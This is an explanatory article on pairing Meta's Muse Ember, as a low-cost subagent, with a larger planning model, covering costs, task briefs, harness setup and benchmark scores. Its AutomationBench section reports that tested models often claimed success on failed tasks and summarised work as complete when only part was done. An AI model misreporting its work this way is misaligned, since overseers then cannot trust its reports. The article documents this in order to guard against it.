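# Muse Ember as a low-cost subagent model in multi-model agent pipelines

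## What Muse Ember is and what a subagent does

Muse Ember is a small, inexpensive language model that Meta released on 9 November 2026. Meta built it for AI agents, which are language models that work through a job one action at a time, and especially for the short steps that agents repeat often. Meta recommends using a larger, more expensive model to plan the job and Ember to carry out the pieces.

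### One bug and its many small steps

Suppose an online shop's search page drops the last item when the results run to more than one page, and an automated test for that page has started to fail. The code spans several thousand files. Whoever fixes this has maybe three or four real decisions to make, such as whether the fault lies in the code that counts the items or the code that displays them, whether it is safe to change a function that five other pages may also use or better to keep the fix local, and whether the test itself is wrong. The rest is routine: running the test, reading the error, searching for the function's name, opening the file, looking up who last changed it, editing a line, and running the test again.

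Fixing a single bug can take an agent dozens of commands. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (De Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) describes a test in which Muse Spark, an earlier Meta model, was given a bug from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real faults in open-source software. The model worked in an isolated container with two tools, one for running commands and one for writing files. It fixed the bug with 48 shell commands that it chose itself, some of which searched the project's version history for the change that had introduced the fault. On an easier task, a sample project with five planted bugs and a test suite to check the result, Spark fixed all five, averaging 7.6 turns.

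The guide doesn't specify how many of the 48 commands took real judgement. The case for a model like Ember depends on the guess that few of them did.

A language model run this way is an *agent*. It chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The model can only produce text, so it needs software, called the *harness*, to supply the tools, run the actions and keep track of the history. To run the test, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and fills in its arguments (here, "run" and the command that starts the test). The harness runs the function, labels the output so that the model can match it to the request, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. In de Paola and colleagues' example code, the whole loop takes fewer than ten lines.

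Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are usually parts of words, and providers charge by the token. The *context window* is the most tokens a model can take into account in one call. It matters because the model keeps no memory between calls, so the 48th call has to include the instructions and whatever happened in the first 47.

Suppose a job opens with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and each call after the first adds 1,000 tokens of commands and output to the history. By the 48th call, the history is 52,000 tokens long. Because the model reads the whole history on every call, it has by then read about 1.37 million input tokens in total, 96% of which it had read before. Providers therefore store the repeated tokens, called *cached input*, and charge less for them. Even at the lower rate, cached input can make up most of the cost, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis reports for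 its agentic evaluations in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

The last setting is *reasoning effort*, which controls how much a model may think before it answers. De Paola and colleagues warn developers that Meta bills Spark's thinking tokens as output, and they advise matching the effort to the task. Searching for a function name presumably needs very little, but Ember's published scores come from the top two settings, xhigh and max.

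### Handing part of the job to another agent

One agent could do the whole repair itself, or it could start other agents and give each a part. The *orchestrator* is the model that plans the job, splits it up, hands out the parts and combines the results. Each agent it starts is a *subagent*, which does one bounded subtask in its own context and then reports back. GitHub's *Agents and Subagents* calls the subagent a "temporary worker" that the main agent launches for a narrower task.

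In the shop example, the orchestrator might ask a subagent to find every use of the suspect function in the code. The subagent searches, opens thirty files, discards most of them and returns a list of eight file names with line numbers. The orchestrator adds only those eight lines to its history, instead of thirty files that it would have to reread at every later call.

GitHub's reasons for using subagents are keeping the context clean, working in parallel and giving a worker more specialised instructions. Price isn't among them, and a subagent doesn't have to be a cheaper model. One recipe in the guide by de Paola and colleagues sets up a product manager, two engineers and a technical writer as separate agents, and all four run on Muse Spark. Splitting the work can even increase the cost because, as OpenAI's *Subagents* points out, each subagent does its own model and tool work.

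Whether to run subagents on a small model is a separate choice, and companies that make coding agents have handled it differently. OpenAI lets its Codex agent pick a small model for fast scans and a larger one, at higher effort, for more demanding reasoning. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in subagent called Explore that finds files and searches code but can't edit anything. This work is close to ideal for a cheap model, and for a while Explore always ran on Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line. According to Anthropic's documentation, Explore now uses the main conversation's model by default (capped at the Opus tier on Anthropic's own API), and users who want Haiku have to ask for it. At least one large vendor has therefore moved its default away from the pattern Meta is promoting, which is a reason not to treat the pattern as settled practice, though it doesn't show that the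 pattern fails.

### The release

Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) gives a list price of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Developers call the model as muse-ember-1.0, according to *IA : Meta lance Muse Ember, un modèle léger* (2026) in the French trade magazine Le Monde Informatique. The model's context window is 1 million tokens, and a single response can be up to 512,000 tokens long.

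Most subtasks need far less than a million tokens of context. The invented bug fix above peaked at 52,000. The large window matters more when a subagent has to read long documents or a big part of a codebase at once.

Ember produces text, and according to Meta it accepts text, images, audio and video. A subagent could then read a screenshot of the broken search page or listen to a recorded meeting without passing the file to another model. So far, only Meta's claim supports the audio and video input. The software directory TrustList notes in *Muse Ember* (2026) that Artificial Analysis lists only text and image input.

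Developers can reach Ember through the Meta Model API, a paid service for calling Meta's models from other software, and through Muse Code, Meta's own coding agent and so one of the harnesses in which Ember can run. TrustList, citing Meta, adds Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud, while Artificial Analysis lists only Meta's two channels. A company that keeps its data with either cloud provider will want to check whether Ember is available there.

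### Ember's place beside Spark and Wonder

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in the Muse family, on 8 April 2026. It was also the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the research unit Meta had set up the year before, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Spark has since become the family's model for coding and agent work. Meta released a new version of it alongside Muse Code in August and trained the two together, according to a passage Willison (2026) quotes in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*. Meta later released Spark 1.3, again advertising better coding.

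Muse Wonder is for the hardest problems. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on 12 October, introduced two models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and called them the company's most capable. Wonder was released on both the Meta Model API and Muse Code, but Wonder Full was available only to Muse Code subscribers. Unless that has changed, a developer who builds a pipeline on the API can pair Ember with Wonder but not with Wonder Full.

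Ember and Spark overlap more than this line-up suggests, because Meta offers both for coding. They seem to differ in the size of the task. Spark is meant to take a coding job from start to finish, as it did with the 48 commands, while Ember is meant to take a subtask that another model has already defined.

Meta hasn't published how many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) Ember has, as Le Monde Informatique notes. Meta calls Ember its "smallest" model, but it's a little unclear whether that counts Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from August that anyone can download and run on their own machine. If it does, Ember has fewer than 30 billion parameters. If "smallest" covers only the models Meta sells through its own service, Ember could be larger.

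### What Meta has said about the training

According to TrustList, Meta says Ember is the first model it trained using Muse Wonder Full. Deutscher (2026), in *Meta introduces Muse Ember to power cost-efficient AI agents*, reports the same claim but calls Wonder Full "Muse Wonder". Meta had said in the October announcement that it would use Wonder to develop specialised models.

"Trained using" could mean several things. Wonder Full might have written practice problems for Ember or graded its answers. It might have produced answers for Ember to imitate, a method known as distillation. Or it might have written the training code and run experiments, in which case Ember needn't have been trained on any of its output. Deutscher, a journalist, notes that Meta didn't specify which part of the work it automated, and reasonably guesses that it was post-training, the stage at which a developer refines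 an existing model on additional data.

Accounts of Ember are vaguer than those of Glimmer and don't say whether it was distilled from another model. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) says that Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse, and PyTorch's *Fast, On Device Agentic AI with Muse Glimmer on ExecuTorch* (2026) names the teacher as Muse Spark.

If Ember learned by imitating Wonder Full, it may share some of its blind spots, and a Wonder model would then be worse at checking Ember's work than an unrelated model of similar ability. If Wonder Full only wrote training code, there's much less reason to worry. Meta hasn't disclosed enough to tell which it was.

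### Meta's three claims

Meta's broadest claim is that Ember suits "the work agents repeat all day", which it lists as tool calls, coding subtasks, routing (deciding which model, tool or queue should handle a piece of work), extraction and long document parsing. These tasks require quite different skills, and a model could easily be good at pulling dates out of contracts and poor at repairing code. Meta's announcement also quotes business partners who tried Ember early. One of them, Saoud Rizwan, founder of the coding-agent company Cline, recommends it to teams "cutting costs by running it as the subagent in their harness". Meta chose which partners to quote, and Rizwan's recommendation includes no figures.

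Meta's claim about performance is narrower and easier to check. Meta says that Ember matches the best score of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, at about a third of the cost. The score is from the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles from nine benchmarks of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The cost is the average bill for one task in that index. Artificial Analysis points out that Ember and Haiku have identical prices for input and output tokens, so the saving must come from something other than those prices. The comparison is also between two small models, so it doesn't show whether Ember can replace Wonder on a given step, which someone splitting up a job needs to know.

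Le Monde Informatique reports that Meta recommends pairing the two models, with Wonder planning and handling complex problems while Ember executes repetitive operations. The article cites no measurements of how well this works. Index scores don't measure it either, because they rate each model alone. Ember's score reflects its performance when it can see the whole task, whereas a subagent sees only what the orchestrator passes on. Ember might do better than its score suggests if it receives a clear, well-bounded instruction, but a bad instruction could make it fail a subtask it would have managed alone.

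## How a larger model plans and hands work to Ember

In the pairing Meta recommends, Muse Wonder writes Ember's input and receives its output. Ember doesn't normally receive the user's request. Deutscher notes that applications often divide work this way, and Meta says it optimised Ember for the subagent's role.

Anthropic has documented a similar handoff, including the exact prompts. *Coordinator pattern* (Abrams, 2026) pairs Claude Fable 5, an expensive model, with workers that run on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5. Their task is to find the entrance fee and reservation rules for the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States, and to check each of the twenty facts on the National Park Service's site. Fable plans the research and writes the answer, and the workers do all the reading. The steps would be much the same for Wonder and Ember.

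### From the request to the report

The orchestrator starts with more information about the job than any other model will have. It uses the developer's message, the project's standing instructions and any earlier conversation to write a plan. For the online shop's broken search page, the plan might be to reproduce the failure, find what else uses the suspect function, look up why someone last changed it, decide where the fault lies, make the edit and rerun the test.

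Only some of this work is worth delegating. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, a task is ready to delegate when you can name its output and the point where that output rejoins the main job. Finding the uses of a function passes this test because the output is a list, which the orchestrator needs before choosing a fix. "Work out what's wrong" doesn't really pass. OpenAI similarly advises developers to keep short tasks and dependent steps in the main agent. Repairing one bug is mostly a chain of dependent steps, so perhaps only two or three subtasks in the shop example could run in parallel. Delegating the others would need to have a benefit other than speed.

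A mistake in the plan is hard for subagents to catch, because each answers only the question it gets. Abrams ran the national parks job twice, once with the team and once with a single Fable agent. Both runs checked all twenty facts on the official site, but in both the model had listed the ten parks from memory. The list wrongly included Kings Canyon, which is twelfth by area, and left out Great Smoky Mountains. When the premise matters, Abrams suggests delegating one more task to check it.

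Next, the orchestrator writes a brief for each subtask. In Anthropic's system, the tool that starts a worker accepts only a name and a piece of text. The worker therefore receives that text and the standing prompt its developer gave it, but none of the conversation that led up to the task. The orchestrator, in turn, isn't given the worker's standing prompt or even a description of the worker. Unless the developer describes the workers accurately in the orchestrator's own prompt, the orchestrator may write briefs that don't suit them.

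Other systems pass more context to their subagents. In OpenAI's multi-agent tool, the orchestrator uses the `fork_turns` setting to choose how much of its context a subagent receives. In Claude Code, most subagents load the project's instruction file and a summary of its version control status, but Anthropic has the built-in Explore and Plan subagents skip both to keep them fast and cheap.

Copying the whole conversation to a subagent gives up much of the benefit of a separate context. If the orchestrator has a 52,000-token history, as in the earlier bug-fix example, and copies it to three subagents, they take in 156,000 tokens before they start work, and each rereads its copy on every call.

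The harness now starts a new conversation for each subagent, with its brief and tools. Abrams switches off everything except web search and page fetching, partly to keep a cheap model out of the file system and partly for security. The workers read web pages that anyone could have written, and a worker that can only search, fetch and report can't do much harm if a page misleads it.

A developer has to set these limits in the configuration, because stating them in a brief doesn't enforce them. The configuration is easy to get wrong. De Paola and colleagues say that the product manager in their four-agent team has no file access, but the sample command that sets up the role includes the file toolset.

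In Abrams's recipe, the orchestrator also chooses how many workers to start, so a badly posed question could cause it to keep starting more. Abrams therefore sets a $10 spending cap for the whole session, which pauses when it reaches that limit.

Each subagent then works in its own context. Suppose finding the uses of the shop's function means opening thirty files of 2,000 tokens each, and the orchestrator has fifteen calls left after the search. If it opens the files itself, each of those calls includes an extra 60,000 input tokens, or 900,000 in total. If it delegates with a 300-token brief and gets a 200-token report, each call includes an extra 500 input tokens, or 7,500 in total.

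A subagent that opens three files at a time still reads about 330,000 tokens over the search, because it also rereads its own history. But the cheaper model does this reading, and the subagent's history ends with the subtask.

When a subagent returns a short report, the orchestrator can't see what was left out. Abrams warns that when a task needs expert judgement on the raw material, as with a subtle document, a cheap model may drop the part that mattered. The recipe reduces this risk by requiring workers to include web addresses and quotations and to say what remains uncertain. For code, file names and line numbers serve the same purpose. If one line in the report looks odd, the orchestrator can open the file it cites without reading the other 29.

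When a report arrives, the orchestrator accepts it, retries the step or does the step itself. It must first confirm that the subagent has finished, and OpenAI warns that a completed "wait" action doesn't guarantee this. If a report is incomplete, Abrams has the orchestrator send a follow-up question to the same worker, which still has the pages it read. If the worker hit a technical error such as a timeout, the orchestrator gives the same question to a new worker. Abrams doesn't specify how to handle a report that is complete but wrong. A new worker is probably the better choice there, because the old one would reread its own mistake on every call.

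Abrams's orchestrator can't do the step itself because it has no tools. This ensures that the expensive model never reads web pages, but if two workers fail, it can only brief a third. Wonder in a coding harness could run the search itself, but the search would be billed at Wonder's price and the files would stay in its history. Developers don't yet know how often Ember will fail on their subtasks, so it seems sensible to begin with an orchestrator that can read files, and to remove that ability later if it does too much of the reading itself.

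### A vague brief and a good one

Suppose Wonder suspects a function called `page_bounds`, which returns the positions of the first and last items to show on a page. The search page stops one short of the last position and so loses an item. Wonder could make the function return a number one higher, but any page that already adds 1 for itself would then show an item too many. Before choosing a fix, Wonder needs to know which pages do that. It could ask Ember like this:

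> Look into how `page_bounds` is used and check whether it's safe to change.

Or like this:

> Goal: find every call to `page_bounds` and say whether the calling code adds 1 to the second number it gets back. I need this to decide whether to change the function or only the search page.
>
> Inputs: the function is in `shop/paging.py`. Search `shop/` and `tests/`, and skip `vendor/`.
>
> Tools: text search and file reading. Don't edit or run anything.
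>
> Output: one line per call, with the file, line number, line of code, and "adds 1", "doesn't" or "unclear". Don't recommend a fix. Finish with the search terms you used.

There don't seem to be any published tests of Ember on good and bad briefs, so how it would handle each is an educated guess.

The first brief doesn't include the change Wonder is planning, so Ember can't judge whether it is safe. Ember would probably search for the function's name, open the first few files, find that the function has tests, and report that several pages use it and that a change should be fine as long as the tests pass. Even if all of that were true, the report would leave out which pages add 1. Ember might also treat "look into" as permission to fix things and edit the function. A larger model might infer the real question from the code, but Wonder had already worked it out and didn't include it in the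 brief.

With the second brief, Ember has one search to run and one thing to check in each result, so it doesn't need to understand the bug. Suppose it returns eight lines showing that the search page doesn't add 1, five other pages do, and two tests expect the current value. That gives Wonder enough information to leave the function alone and fix the search page.

Two of the smaller instructions help prevent mistakes. The first allows Ember to answer "unclear". Some page may pass the number through another function first, and a model that has to pick between two answers will pick one even if it can't tell which is right. The second asks Ember to report its search terms. A plain text search will miss a file that imports `page_bounds` under a different name, and Wonder can't tell from a list of eight results that a ninth is missing. If it sees that Ember searched only for the original name,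 it might notice the gap.

A brief can be much shorter when a test defines success. An example for Muse Spark in the guide by de Paola and colleagues names a failing test file, asks the model to read it and the code it tests and fix the bug, and gives the exact command to run afterwards. This two-line brief would be a good one for Ember too. Searches and summaries need longer briefs because no test will fail if the answer is wrong.

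Wonder can also split a job too finely. Each worker has a fixed setup cost, and Abrams found that dividing the same work into more and narrower briefs raised the total cost. Wonder should do a step itself if writing the brief would take longer.

### Running the pair in Muse Code

Muse Code already has most of the features this loop needs. *Meta Muse Code review* (Kira, 2026) describes them in detail and quotes Meta's documentation. Kira works for eesel, a company that sells its own AI agents. The review dates from August, when Muse Code was in beta and neither Wonder nor Ember was out, so some details may have changed.

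When a job splits into several tasks, Muse Code automatically starts a subagent for each one and gives it a separate *worktree* in Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* describes a worktree as a separate working directory with its own files and branch that shares the project's history. Two subagents can therefore edit the same file without overwriting each other. Each commits its changes to its own branch, and the parent agent reviews or merges the branches one at a time. The parent can list its subagents with the `subagent_status` tool.

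Each worktree starts from the parent's latest commit, so the subagent presumably doesn't get the parent's uncommitted edits. If the parent writes "I've already fixed the counting code" in a brief but hasn't committed the fix, Ember would then be working with the old code.

The separation also keeps a subagent's changes out of the parent's branch until they are merged. In a demonstration by Meta, one subagent fixed a bug and passed the full test suite in its own worktree, while one of the same tests kept failing on the parent's branch. When Ember reports that the tests pass, the result applies only to its own copy, so Wonder has to merge the branch and rerun the tests to check whether they pass in the project.

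The number of subagents that can run at once depends on the host. In that demonstration, four of the six ran at once and the other two queued. Pressing Escape interrupts only the current turn, and stopping the subagents requires the separate `/stop` command.

Muse Code keeps an *event log*, a plain text file for each session that records every model call, tool run, approval and edit. The log is mainly there so that Muse Code can rebuild the conversation after a crash and carry on. It doesn't show whether an action interrupted by the crash had finished. If Ember was writing a file, for example, the log lists the outcome as unknown, and the agent has to check the file before trying again.

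The log also keeps what the reports leave out. Wonder may receive only a 200-token summary, but a developer who doubts it can look up each file Ember opened.

Muse Code also has longer-lived helpers. According to the South African trade site IT-Online, specialised background agents stay active for the whole session and choose when to report to the main agent, which saves them from gathering the same information twice. But they have a longer history to reread than short-lived subagents do, which would be easier to afford at Ember's prices than at Wonder's. IT-Online also describes a `/plan` command, which turns a task into a plan for the user to approve, and a `/grill` command, which stress-tests the plan. A person who reads the plan might catch something like the Kings Canyon mistake before any subagent starts work.

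Wonder looks like a reasonable choice for the planning role. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* that Meta gave it two features, Active Memory and Active Focus, to help agents retain context, recover from mistakes and keep going on longer tasks. An orchestrator needs all of those abilities, though Keverenge is summarising Meta's claims rather than a test. Using Wonder Full as the planner requires an upper-tier Muse Code plan, according to Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks coding agents.

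Meta doesn't seem to have documented how Muse Code picks the model for a subagent. This hardly mattered in August, when Spark 1.2 was the default in Muse Code and *Models*, Meta's list for its API, contained only versions of Spark. Muse Code now offers Wonder and Ember as well, so whether the pairing saves any money depends on how the subagent's model is chosen. Muse Code might give each subagent the main agent's model, automatically choose Ember for simple tasks, or leave the choice to the user. A developer can probably find out by running a small job with Wonder and checking the event log for which model handled each call.

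### Building the pair on the Model API

On the Meta Model API, the developer names a model in every request, so there is no doubt about which model is used. The developer also has to write the handoff, but that is less work than it sounds.

The program runs one agent loop with Wonder. Wonder has a tool, which the developer might name `delegate`, that takes a brief as its argument. When Wonder calls it, the program starts a second loop that sends muse-ember-1.0 the brief and a short list of permitted tools. Ember searches and reads until it replies without calling a tool, and the program returns that reply to Wonder as the output of `delegate`, just as it would return any other tool's output.

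Giving Ember a separate context takes almost no extra work. In one of the API's request formats, Meta's server stores the conversation, and the program continues it by citing the ID of the previous response, as de Paola and colleagues show. Ember's first request leaves out the ID, so Ember starts with only the brief. The program can also set the reasoning effort separately for each model. Ember can call only the functions that its own loop supplies, so it cannot use tools outside its permitted list.

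The developer gives up everything else Muse Code supplies. A program built this way needs its own log, a cap on the number of subagents, a rule for retries and, if several subagents will edit code, its own worktrees. It also needs the right name for Wonder. A request to the API's model list returns the names an account can use.

Developers can put Ember into a harness that already supports subagents. Meta's Model API accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so many existing coding agents can call Meta's models with a small settings change. Cline makes one such agent. In Meta's announcement, its founder, Saoud Rizwan, recommends Ember for this use and says it "excels at" subagent work such as coding and document analysis.

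Rizwan was speaking as a launch partner and had also endorsed Muse Spark in Meta's July developer guide. Rizwan didn't specify in the statement which teams run Ember this way or which model does their planning. The statement is decent evidence that a company that knows coding agents considers the arrangement workable, but it offers little evidence of how well it works.

### Who chooses the worker's model at Anthropic and OpenAI

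In Abrams's recipe, the developer chooses each agent's model and names it in the agent's definition, so it is always clear which model is doing the reading. The system copies the worker's definition when the developer creates the orchestrator, so a developer who later switches the workers to a cheaper model has to update the orchestrator too. Otherwise, it will keep starting workers with the old model.

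Abrams's workers run on Sonnet, one tier above Haiku, which is Anthropic's cheapest model and the one Meta compares Ember with. The team cost less than a single Fable agent held to the same standard of checking, but that result is for mid-tier workers, and Ember would be a tier lower.

In OpenAI's multi-agent tool, by contrast, subagents share the model the developer names in the request, according to OpenAI, so a GPT-6.2 Astra orchestrator gets Astra subagents. OpenAI's Agents API, which runs whole agent sessions on a developer's behalf, doesn't show a separate model setting for subagents either. Its agents share one set of files instead of each having a worktree, so agents that edit the same file have to coordinate.

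The multi-agent tool also adds an instruction, which developers can't remove, that all agents in the team are "equally intelligent and capable". That's accurate when they all run on the same model, but it would mislead Wonder when its workers run on Ember. An orchestrator that treats its workers as equals is likely to write something closer to the vague brief, without specifying which directory to search or what counts as an answer. A developer who builds the pairing by hand should probably say in Wonder's prompt that the workers run on a smaller model and need complete instructions.

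Codex subagents can run on a different model from their parent, but according to OpenAI they inherit the parent's model and reasoning effort unless the user's prompt, the general configuration or the subagent's own settings file specifies otherwise. This default can be expensive. *Sub-Agent Model Routing in Multi-Agent V2* (2026) is a guide for developers whose orchestrator, running on the costly GPT-5.6 Sol, starts seven copies of itself. It recommends Sol at high effort for the main agent, the mid-priced Terra as the default for subagents, and Luna, the cheapest of the three, at low effort for a read-only "scout" that finds files.

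Ember would fit the scout's role well. But if Muse Code follows the same rule as Codex, a developer who opens a session with Wonder and changes nothing else will get Wonder in every role and pay Wonder's rates for all of them.

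## Routing, tool calls and document parsing

Aside from coding, Meta recommends Ember for routing, tool calls, extraction and long document parsing. The public evidence for these uses is uneven. Ember has an excellent score on a tool-call benchmark and middling scores on documents, and none of the ten rows in Meta's results table tests routing on its own.

### Two kinds of routing

Ember can be the router, which reads each incoming item and picks a destination, or one of the destinations that Wonder or an ordinary program chooses from. Meta seems to mean the router when it includes routing among Ember's jobs, while Deutscher describes Ember as a destination.

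As a router, Ember needs the item, the list of destinations and the rules for choosing between them. Its output can be a single label. Suppose the online shop sorts its support mail into four queues (billing, delivery, technical and other), and a customer writes that the last search result never shows up and that the shop has charged them twice. Ember might return this:

```
{"queue": "technical", "reason": "search results missing an item"}
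```

The harness can check that "technical" is one of the four permitted labels, but not that a message from someone who has paid twice should go to billing instead. The message sits in the technical queue until an engineer reads it and passes it on. The resulting delay of perhaps a day and the few minutes of two people's time matter far more than the cost of the tokens.

Routing gets harder when the router has to look up the facts it needs. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* includes an example. Zapier sells software that links web applications, and AutomationBench tests whether AI agents can do that kind of work. In the example, the agent has to mark a deal with a customer called Meridian Corp as won, then send a notice to the right team. The routing policy is in an email that the agent must find. Notices about "enterprise" customers go to the executive team, and notices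 about "mid-market" customers go to the vice-president of sales. A spreadsheet lists Meridian's tier twice, as "mid-market" in a row from December and as "enterprise" in a newer row from January.

An agent that stops at the December row sends the notice to the vice-president of sales. Nothing looks wrong, because the address exists and the email arrives, but the executive team doesn't hear about a €120,000 deal. If the agent also uses the old row for the exchange rate, the notice values the deal at $132,000 instead of $156,000. Meridian's parent company has a critical support case open, so the policy requires a second notice to the support escalation team. An agent that doesn't check the parent company won't send it.

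Most of the difficulty is in finding the current tier, and choosing the address is trivial once the agent has it. A developer using Ember as a router would probably do well to have the harness look up the tier and put it in the prompt with the policy, so that Ember only has to choose the address.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) requires the agent to record any such judgement in a form that a program can check, for example by placing an item in a queue. The benchmark therefore covers some routing, but its overall score combines routing with everything else it tests.

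The cost of routing a task to the wrong model depends heavily on which model gets it by mistake. Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of an Intelligence Index task at $0.14 for Ember and $6.95 for Wonder, both at max effort. If Wonder does a task that Ember could have done, the developer wastes $6.81. If Ember tries a task that is too hard for it and Wonder redoes it, the total is $7.09, only 2% more than using Wonder alone. Index tasks are bigger than most subtasks, so the ratio is more useful here than the dollar amounts.

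This seems to favour sending Ember almost any task, as long as someone notices when it fails. The harm from an unnoticed wrong answer depends on what it affects later in the job, not on token prices. It may therefore be better to choose Ember's tasks by how easy a failure would be to notice than by how hard the tasks look.

### Three requests and what links them

To write a tool call, the model needs a goal and a description of the available tools. Most useful jobs need several calls, each depending on the one before.

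In one sample task from Shepard and Salimans, a user asks the agent to find the latest unread email from the facilities team about a fire drill and enter the drill in Asana, a task-tracking program. The agent must first check a spreadsheet of rules about which emails it may act on. Afterward, it should post a note in a channel on Slack, a messaging service.

The agent has two tools. The `search` tool looks for keywords in the descriptions of about 500 *endpoints*, the addresses where applications accept particular kinds of request, and returns the five best matches. The `execute` tool sends a request with a method, an address and sometimes a body. The usual methods are GET for reading data, POST for creating it and PATCH for changing it.

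To find the email, the agent might use `execute` to send this request. (All three requests here are simplified, and the message ID is made up.)

```
{"method": "GET",
 "url": "<gmail>/v1/users/me/messages?q=from:facilities+is:unread"}
```

The result is a list of messages. The agent picks one and requests its text:

```
{"method": "GET",
 "url": "<gmail>/v1/users/me/messages/msg-0915"}
```

The email contains a name for the task, a due date of 18 February and the tag "Compliance". The agent copies the name and date into a request to the second application:

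```
{"method": "POST",
 "url": "<asana>/1.0/tasks",
 "body": {"name": "Monthly Fire Drill Checklist — February",
          "due_on": "2026-02-18",
          "project": "proj_facilities"}}
```

Asana returns an ID for the new task. The agent uses that ID in two more POST requests, one to move the task to the February section and one to add the tag. A final POST request puts the note in Slack.

If the agent leaves out a required field, the application returns an error that the model can read before trying again. Mistakes that don't cause errors are worse. In this task, the inbox contains two newer unread emails from the facilities team, one marked as a draft and the other as superseded, and the rules in the spreadsheet forbid acting on either. An agent that takes the newest email will create the wrong task. Because each request uses values from an earlier result, that mistake carries through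 to Asana and Slack even though every request succeeds.

Shepard and Salimans found several other common failures in the models they tested in April. The models gave up when a generic search found nothing, or assumed the data would be in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. Given a list of twelve emails, they often processed only some and then wrote a summary as if they had processed them all. They also paraphrased text they were supposed to copy exactly.

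When the models failed a task, they usually reported success. Anthropic's Opus did so in 72% of its failures, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%. These models are all older than Ember, and there doesn't seem to be a published figure for Ember. The problem is particularly serious for a subagent, because Wonder normally receives only the report. A simple precaution is to have Ember read the record again after changing it and include the stored values in its report. To catch cases where Ember used the wrong email, Wonder would also need that email's sender, date and subject.

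### AutomationBench-AA and its two scores

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of Zapier's benchmark, AutomationBench-AA, on 657 tasks that Zapier keeps private. The tasks cover finance, HR, marketing, operations, sales and support. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), they take place in 40 simulated applications, including Gmail, Salesforce and Slack. The model gets one attempt at each task, with up to 50 turns. A program then checks the data in the applications, rather than the agent's account of what it did, against about 18 assertions per task, or nearly 12,000 in total.

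Artificial Analysis sorts the assertions into *objectives*, which the agent must make true, and *guardrails*, which are true at the start and must stay true. The fire drill task has five objectives, including the correct due date and the Compliance tag. It also has six guardrails, including that the agent posts nothing in the company's general Slack channel.

There are three ways to turn these checks into a percentage. Artificial Analysis defines "Score" as the share of objectives that the model completes in each task, with a zero for any task in which it breaks a guardrail, averaged over all 657. "Tasks Completed" is the share of tasks in which the model completes every objective and breaks no guardrail. A third figure, "Objectives Completed", ignores guardrails altogether. Two imperfect attempts at the fire drill task show how far apart they can be:

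| Metric | Agent forgets the tag but does everything else | Agent does everything but also posts in the general channel |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 80% | 0% |
| Tasks Completed | Not completed | Not completed |
| Objectives Completed | 80% | 100% |

This probably explains a large discrepancy in Ember's published results. Artificial Analysis reports 68.1% for Ember at max effort, level with Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Meta reports only 37.8 for Ember at the same effort and under the same benchmark name. Meta's table lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 13.9 and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, at 20.2.

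The 68.1% is the Score, because Artificial Analysis uses that metric in its Intelligence Index. Meta's 37.8 looks like Tasks Completed. GPT-6 Astra had a Score of 68.5% and completed 41.6% of tasks, so 68.1% and 37.8% would be a fairly normal pair. The difference in metrics is a pretty safe inference, but still an inference, because Meta's announcement doesn't label its figure and Artificial Analysis didn't include Tasks Completed in its article on Ember.

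If the 37.8% figure is correct, Ember got about 248 of the 657 tasks entirely right and left something missing or broken in the other 409. The 68.1% score includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of tasks Ember finished. The 37.8% is more relevant to a developer who plans to let Ember update a customer database unattended, while the 68.1% is more useful to one who plans to have Wonder check the result and fill in what is missing.

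Either way, Ember does very well for its price. On Meta's figures, it has nearly twice Luna's score and 2.7 times Haiku's. (Deutscher gives the lead as 17%, but Ember leads Luna by more than 17 percentage points.) The tie with Wonder is perhaps the best evidence for Meta's recommended pairing, since it suggests that paying for Wonder gains little on this kind of work. However, the tie is in Score, and there are no published Tasks Completed figures for Wonder. If the inference about Meta's figure is right, Astra fully completed about 25 more tasks than Ember with almost the same Score, so Ember may leave small things undone slightly more often than a big model does.

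Other models have since done better, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon now leads Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* with a Score of 79.3%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.8% but completed 94% of objectives, so most of what it lost must have come from tasks where it did the work but broke a guardrail. In a real company those failures would often be more serious than incomplete work, because someone can add a missing tag in a few seconds but can't unsend an email to the wrong customer.

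Performance also varies by department. When Artificial Analysis launched its version in July, the models completed about a third of the objectives in finance and around 60% in support and operations. On Zapier's own leaderboard, which counts only fully completed tasks, the best results are now 65% in finance and 43% in HR. An average over all six departments is therefore an unreliable guide to how well Ember would do HR work.

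### What a brief adds

AutomationBench measures an agent working alone from a vague request. A subagent should get a much better brief, and an experiment by Shepard and Salimans suggests how much this might matter.

Each of the benchmark's tasks had a hint sheet, written to make sure the task was solvable. The hints named the endpoints to call and gave clues about the parameters, but left out the values. With the hints, even small models such as Anthropic's Haiku scored around 80% to 100%. Without them, Haiku 4.5 completed 1.5% of the tasks, and the best model of the time completed 9.9%.

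Reducing the number of tools raised scores much less. When Shepard and Salimans gave models only the tools each task needed, Haiku 4.5's score rose from 1.5% to 3.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 9.6% to 14.3%. Limiting tools is still sensible for security, but it doesn't seem to make up for a vague brief.

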